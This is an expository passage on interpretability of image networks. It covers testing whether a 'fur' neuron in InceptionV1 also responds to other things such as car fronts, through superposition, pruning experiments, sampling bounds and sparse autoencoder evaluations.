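*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a system that addresses confirmation bias when studying what a whole model relies on to recognise something. After reaching a conclusion, SAIA generates new images that should score high and others that should score low. Both sets show the object, but only the first shows the property the model is thought to rely on. If the scores don't separate clearly, SAIA starts another round, up to a limit of ten, and most runs stop after two to four. Li and colleagues tested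 SAIA on 130 models they had built with known dependencies of 18 types, and found that the extra rounds improved the results. SAIA also found that YOLOv8, an existing object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

The same self-check would work for a fur neuron. One set of images would show dogs with visible hair and the other dogs without it, in otherwise varied scenes. A person should still look at the images before trusting the activations, because a generator prompted for a hairless sheepdog may well produce one with fur.

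## Checking for responses to things other than dogs and fur

Every comparison so far has been between photographs with more fur and photographs with less. A neuron that responds to fur could give the expected results in all of them and also respond to the fronts of cars. Smoothing a sheepdog's coat would still lower its activation, and putting fur on a teapot would still raise it, because neither photograph contains a car. The photographs with neither dogs nor fur might reveal the response to cars, but only if the researcher happened to include some cars.

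High precision doesn't rule out responses to other things either. In the earlier invented example, 90% of the photographs above the looser threshold showed fur, which left 780 that didn't. Suppose 600 photographs in the validation set show the front of a car, and 150 of these are among the 780. Then 25% of the car photographs pass the threshold, compared with 1.6% of other photographs without fur. The neuron would clearly respond to cars, but its precision for "fur" would still be 90%.

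### A neuron for cats and cars

Unit mixed4e:55 is the standard example of a polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1. Using the diversity term, *Feature Visualization* obtained images of cats and foxes for this neuron, as well as cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues listed cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. The two lists differ slightly, so neither should be treated as complete.

The neuron might respond to all of these things because it simply detects a pair of round shapes. The front of a car has two headlights with a grille between them, a little like two eyes and a muzzle. Olah and colleagues reject this kind of explanation because the synthetic images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. If a pair of round shapes were enough, nothing would have pushed the optimisation to produce whiskers, and the legs are even harder to explain this way. The argument is convincing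 but depends on what people notice in the images, so the neuron's responses to binoculars and pairs of loudspeakers are worth checking.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, tested the idea of a shared feature more directly by studying a neuron in AlexNet that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If one shared feature caused both responses, the same earlier computations would produce both, so it would be impossible to remove one response and keep the other.

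The researchers scored every kernel, the small block of weights that connects one neuron to another:

$$S = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left| a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}} \right|$$

Here $a_{h,w}$ is the kernel's output at one position of an $H \times W$ grid, and $f$ is the activation of the neuron under study. The score estimates how much $f$ depends on that kernel. They calculated the scores from the terrier photographs, kept only the highest-scoring kernels, and tracked the neuron's activations as they reduced the share of kernels kept from 50% to 0.5%. Then they did the same with the cylinders.

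The terrier version of the network lost its response to cylinders before its response to terriers, and the cylinder version did the opposite. The two versions shared most of their first-layer kernels but differed in later layers. As a control, the researchers split the mixed photographs into two random halves and made a version from each. Both responded about equally well to either half, so the separation of terriers from cylinders wasn't just a side effect of removing kernels.

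This is good evidence that the neuron combines separate computations. However, the researchers trained this copy of AlexNet with a penalty that pushes groups of weights towards zero, which may make separate pathways more likely. They also used the pruning method on InceptionV1, so someone could run the same test on mixed4e:55.

### How neurons for dogs can also represent cars

The layer mixed4c contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer has no dedicated car detector and that the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. They call this superposition, meaning that a layer represents a feature through a combination of neurons that also have other functions.

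For example, nine neurons could represent ten features. Suppose each neuron responds to a different dog feature, such as a snout or a floppy ear, with an activation of 9, and a car adds 3 to all nine. A later neuron can detect cars by adding up the nine activations and subtracting 15. A car gives 27 − 15 = 12, while a single dog feature gives 9 − 15 = −6, which the network replaces with zero. Another later neuron can detect floppy ears by subtracting 5 from the ear neuron's activation. A floppy ear gives 9 − 5 = 4, while a car gives 3 − 5 = −2, which also becomes zero.

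The scheme is less reliable when several features appear together. A snout and a floppy ear in one photograph would give the car detector an activation of 18 − 15 = 3, a weak false positive. If a car were parked behind a dog with floppy ears, the ear detector's activation would rise from 4 to 7. This is why Olah and colleagues stress that cars and dogs seldom appear together.

The nine activations can also serve as coordinates in a nine-dimensional space. Each dog feature lies along one axis, and the car feature points equally along all of them, at about 71 degrees to each. Only nine directions in this space can be at exact right angles to one another, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The layer mixed4d has 528 neurons, so its activation space has 528 dimensions.

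Olah and colleagues believe that superposition saves neurons for more important tasks. Their best evidence is that mixed4c already has a neuron for cars alone, so the later mixing can't happen because the network failed to separate cars from dogs. Still, this doesn't establish that the network mixes them to save neurons.

Superposition also makes the weights harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that single connection stands for 25 possible relationships. In a test of one of the nine neurons in the example, cars would produce only a third of the activation that dogs do, so the photographs that activate it most would all show dogs.

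### Facets of one thing, or unrelated things

A neuron that responds to two kinds of photograph isn't necessarily polysemantic. InceptionV1's detector for dog heads facing either way has two facets, but both are dog heads. Olah and colleagues treat a neuron with several facets as polysemantic only if the facets are unrelated. They don't say how to decide whether facets are unrelated, and some cases are hard to classify.

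*SALVE* describes a sparse autoencoder feature in the network ResNet-18 that responds to both churches and petrol pumps. The categories are unrelated, but the pumps are older, column-shaped ones, so "tower" describes both. Suppressing the feature reduced the network's accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, perhaps because churches have other distinctive parts, such as steeples and stained glass. One visual property can therefore matter much more for one category than for another.

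The pruning test also can't tell us whether the inputs a neuron responds to are related. Hamblin and colleagues applied it to a neuron that detects concentric circles, using quarter-circle arcs at different angles. For two of these arcs, the pruned networks that preserved the neuron's response shared very few kernels, with an intersection over union below 0.1. Yet most people would say that this neuron detects one thing. If a network processes two kinds of input separately, that is evidence against a hidden shared feature, but the inputs may still be related.

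A more useful test is whether a single description predicts the response to photographs outside both groups. If "tower" is right, lighthouses and factory chimneys should activate the feature. For mixed4a:143, "surfaces with the colour and texture of fur" would cover both dogs and the spoon, and it predicts a response to some doormats. The description must also exclude some objects. "Hairy or shiny objects" would cover everything that activates mixed4e:55, but it also predicts a response to kettles. Careful people will still disagree about some borderline cases.

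### Searching the photographs without fur

To find a second response, one can search the photographs that the fur hypothesis fails to explain:

1. Collect every held-out photograph above the looser threshold, or a random sample if there are too many to look at.
2. Crop each photograph to the region that produced the maximum activation, at most 107 pixels wide for mixed4a:143.
3. Set aside the crops that show fur, using the written rule from the earlier labelling.
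4. Sort the remaining crops into groups that look alike.
5. For each group, find similar photographs in the whole collection and count how many pass the threshold.
6. Repeat the search at medium and weak activations.

The crop matters because, in a photograph of a car with a dog at the window, the activation may come from the headlights. Excluding the whole photograph because it contains fur would then hide a response to something other than dogs or fur.

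Sorting by eye works for a few hundred crops, but a clustering algorithm can also suggest groups. Hamblin and colleagues found candidate polysemantic neurons by checking whether a neuron's strongest images formed separate clusters according to the activations of the whole layer. For mixed4a:143, one could record all 512 of the layer's activations at the position of the neuron's maximum in each crop and cluster those. The clusters are only suggestions, since car photographs might split into two clusters by colour.

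If one group shows car fronts, that suggests a new hypothesis, that the neuron also responds to car fronts, which needs to be tested on new photographs, for example from the training set. A synthetic image could also help. *Feature Visualization* mentions an older method that starts the optimisation from varied photographs instead of noise to bring out different facets, though with limited success. Starting from one of the car photographs would show whether the optimisation exaggerates the car or gradually replaces it with fur.

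Weaker activations should be sampled by level, as before. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* uses ten equal intervals between zero and the highest observed activation. In the lowest intervals, most photographs will show neither fur nor anything else in common, which is not a problem. A group of similar photographs is worth examining if it is clearly more common in these intervals than among photographs that don't activate the neuron at all.

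### How many photographs to look at

Suppose a share $p$ of the photographs above the threshold shows no fur. The chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a sample in which every photograph shows fur:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Photographs in the random sample, all showing fur | Largest share that could still lack fur |
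|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For larger samples, the bound is close to $3/n$. With 300 photographs, it rises from 1.0% if none lack fur to about 2.6% if three do.

The same calculation applies to anything else, such as car fronts. In the example at the start of this section, 150 of the 7,980 photographs above the looser threshold (1.9%) showed car fronts. A random sample of nine would include none of them 84% of the time, compared with about 0.3% of the time for a random sample of 300. Only 500 photographs pass the strict threshold, few enough to look at them all.

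The formula doesn't apply to the nine strongest photographs, because it assumes that every photograph above the threshold is equally likely to enter the sample. In the nine-neuron example, the top nine would all show dogs even if half of the photographs above the threshold showed cars. A random sample of nine would miss the cars only 0.2% of the time.

The bound also applies only to the collection the sample came from. A neuron might respond to something that is rare in ImageNet but common elsewhere.

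### Testing combinations of neurons

If a layer represents cars through a combination of nine neurons, testing the neurons one by one is awkward. A sparse autoencoder offers another unit to test. It approximates the activations of a whole layer at one position, written as a list $x$ (512 numbers for mixed4a), as a sum of fixed patterns:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across the layer's neurons. The number $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, or how strongly that pattern is present, and $b$ is a constant. There are usually several times as many features as neurons. In the basic version, training minimises

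$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term penalises errors in the approximation, and the second penalises active features, so that few are active at once. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The nine-neuron example shows why this can separate cars from dogs. A car activates all nine neurons at 3. With one feature per neuron, describing these activations takes nine features at 3 each, so the second term is 27λ. A single feature whose direction has length 1 and points equally along all nine axes can describe the same activations with an activation of 9, which reduces the term to 9λ. Training should therefore favour a separate car feature.

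An autoencoder feature has one activation at each position, as a neuron does, so every test for fur can also be applied to a feature. One can make a synthetic image for the feature, write down a hypothesis and test it on held-out photographs. The autoencoder can also help explain a neuron, because the neuron's activation is approximately a constant plus the sum, over all features, of $f_i(x)$ times the neuron's entry in $d_i$. If one feature contributed most of the activation of mixed4a:143 on sheepdogs and a different feature contributed most of it on cars, the neuron would probably be polysemantic.

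*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes a neuron, mixed3b:376, that responds to boundaries and responds more strongly when one side is fur. The paper's autoencoder seemed to split it into a general boundary detector and a detector of fur boundaries in the same orientation. Another neuron, mixed3b:359, responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split into three features: one for each orientation and one for both. Raising $\lambda$ weakened the feature for both orientations and strengthened the other two.

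A trained network's neurons are fixed, but the features an autoencoder finds in it depend on settings such as $\lambda$. If a feature fails a test on photographs, the cause may be the autoencoder rather than the network.

### Evidence that the features are consistent

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) applied the method to layers mixed4a to mixed4e. His autoencoders had 16 times as many features as neurons and kept only the 32 strongest features at each position. He trained each one on about a billion lists of activations from ImageNet photographs. In mixed4d, he found a feature for dogs with fluffy white fur and two that seemed to detect dog legs.

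Bozoukov reports that synthetic images agreed with dataset examples "more often than not", but he gives no count. His label for the first feature doesn't make clear whether the feature responds to white fur or to white dogs. Studying a feature instead of a neuron doesn't remove this confound. Photographs of Persian cats and white rugs would be an obvious next test.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) covers newer networks, including the image encoder DINOv2, and concludes that the features are valid and interpretable. The largest recent study with people, which included the clicking task designed by Colin and colleagues, gives this view some support. The study had 377 participants and about 13,400 responses, and scores on the clicking task ran from 71 to 86, where chance was 50. For each of 559 images, the researchers chose the three features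 that contributed most to a model's prediction, for 1,677 trials per model. Participants found features with concentrated activations much easier to locate.

The written descriptions were less impressive. A program compared each description with image patches from the nine photographs that activated the feature most strongly. Median similarity was between 0.253 and 0.274 across the models, compared with 0.19 for mismatched pairs, and all scores fell between 0.13 and 0.35. People saw only those nine photographs for each feature, so they could easily have missed a second meaning at weaker activations. The study assumes, without testing it, that each feature stands for a single concept.

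### Evidence that they are not

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list three known ways in which features go wrong. Applied to fur, they would look like this:

- Splitting: one feature responds to long white fur and another to short brown fur, and none to fur in general.
- Absorption: a general fur feature stays inactive on poodles because a separate poodle feature covers them.
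- Composition: fur and dog heads merge into one feature because they occur together.

A human label may be split across several features, so the researchers match each label with a group of features. They first pick the feature whose activating photographs best fit the label. They then set aside the labelled photographs that activate it and pick the feature that best fits the rest. They repeat this until adding another feature no longer improves the group's F1 score.

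A good match could still come from a confound, so they also made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one property, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. For each pair they calculate

$$\delta = \max_{i \in G} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in G} z_i$$

where $G$ is the group of features matched to "striped belly", and $z_i$ and $\hat{z}_i$ are 1 if feature $i$ is active before and after the change, and 0 otherwise. Adding the stripes should give $\delta = 1$. This is close to the test of smoothing a dog's coat, except that it records only whether a feature is active, so a large fall that stopped short of zero would not count.

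Klotz and colleagues tested autoencoders on DINOv2 and on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. More features improved the match with human labels but tended to worsen the responses to the changed images. They recommend a moderate number. A larger set of features also gives more chances of a lucky match, which they correct for by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder. Someone who searches thousands of features for the one that best fits "fur" faces the same problem and should confirm the match on photographs not used in the search.

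*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports the most discouraging numbers. Its authors trained three types of autoencoder on three image models and three collections of photographs. For each feature, a language model read captions of image patches from five strongly activating photographs and guessed the concept. It then predicted the feature's activation on patches from five other strong photographs and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, averaged over the features tested:

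| Type of autoencoder | Share of features active at once | Average score | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with the penalty above | about 50% | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK, which keeps a set number of features | about 20% | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit, which picks features one by one | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.28 to 0.43 |

These correlations are low, even though every autoencoder reconstructed the original activations well. Other measures of interpretability were mostly inconsistent with this score and with each other, so a feature that scores well on one may score poorly on another.

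The features may be better than the scores suggest. The basic autoencoder was hardly sparse, with half of its features active at once, and the much sparser matching pursuit version did best. The authors acknowledge that captions lose visual detail ("brown animal" would not distinguish long hair from short), so they cannot tell how much of a low score is due to the features. Features of a language model had scored only about 0.15 with a similar method. Without scores for ordinary neurons on the same task, these scores don't show that the features are less consistent than neurons.

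A sparse autoencoder is a good way to find out which features a fur detector in InceptionV1 may be mixing. An autoencoder feature that seems to detect fur still needs the same search as the neuron, through photographs without fur at every level of activation.
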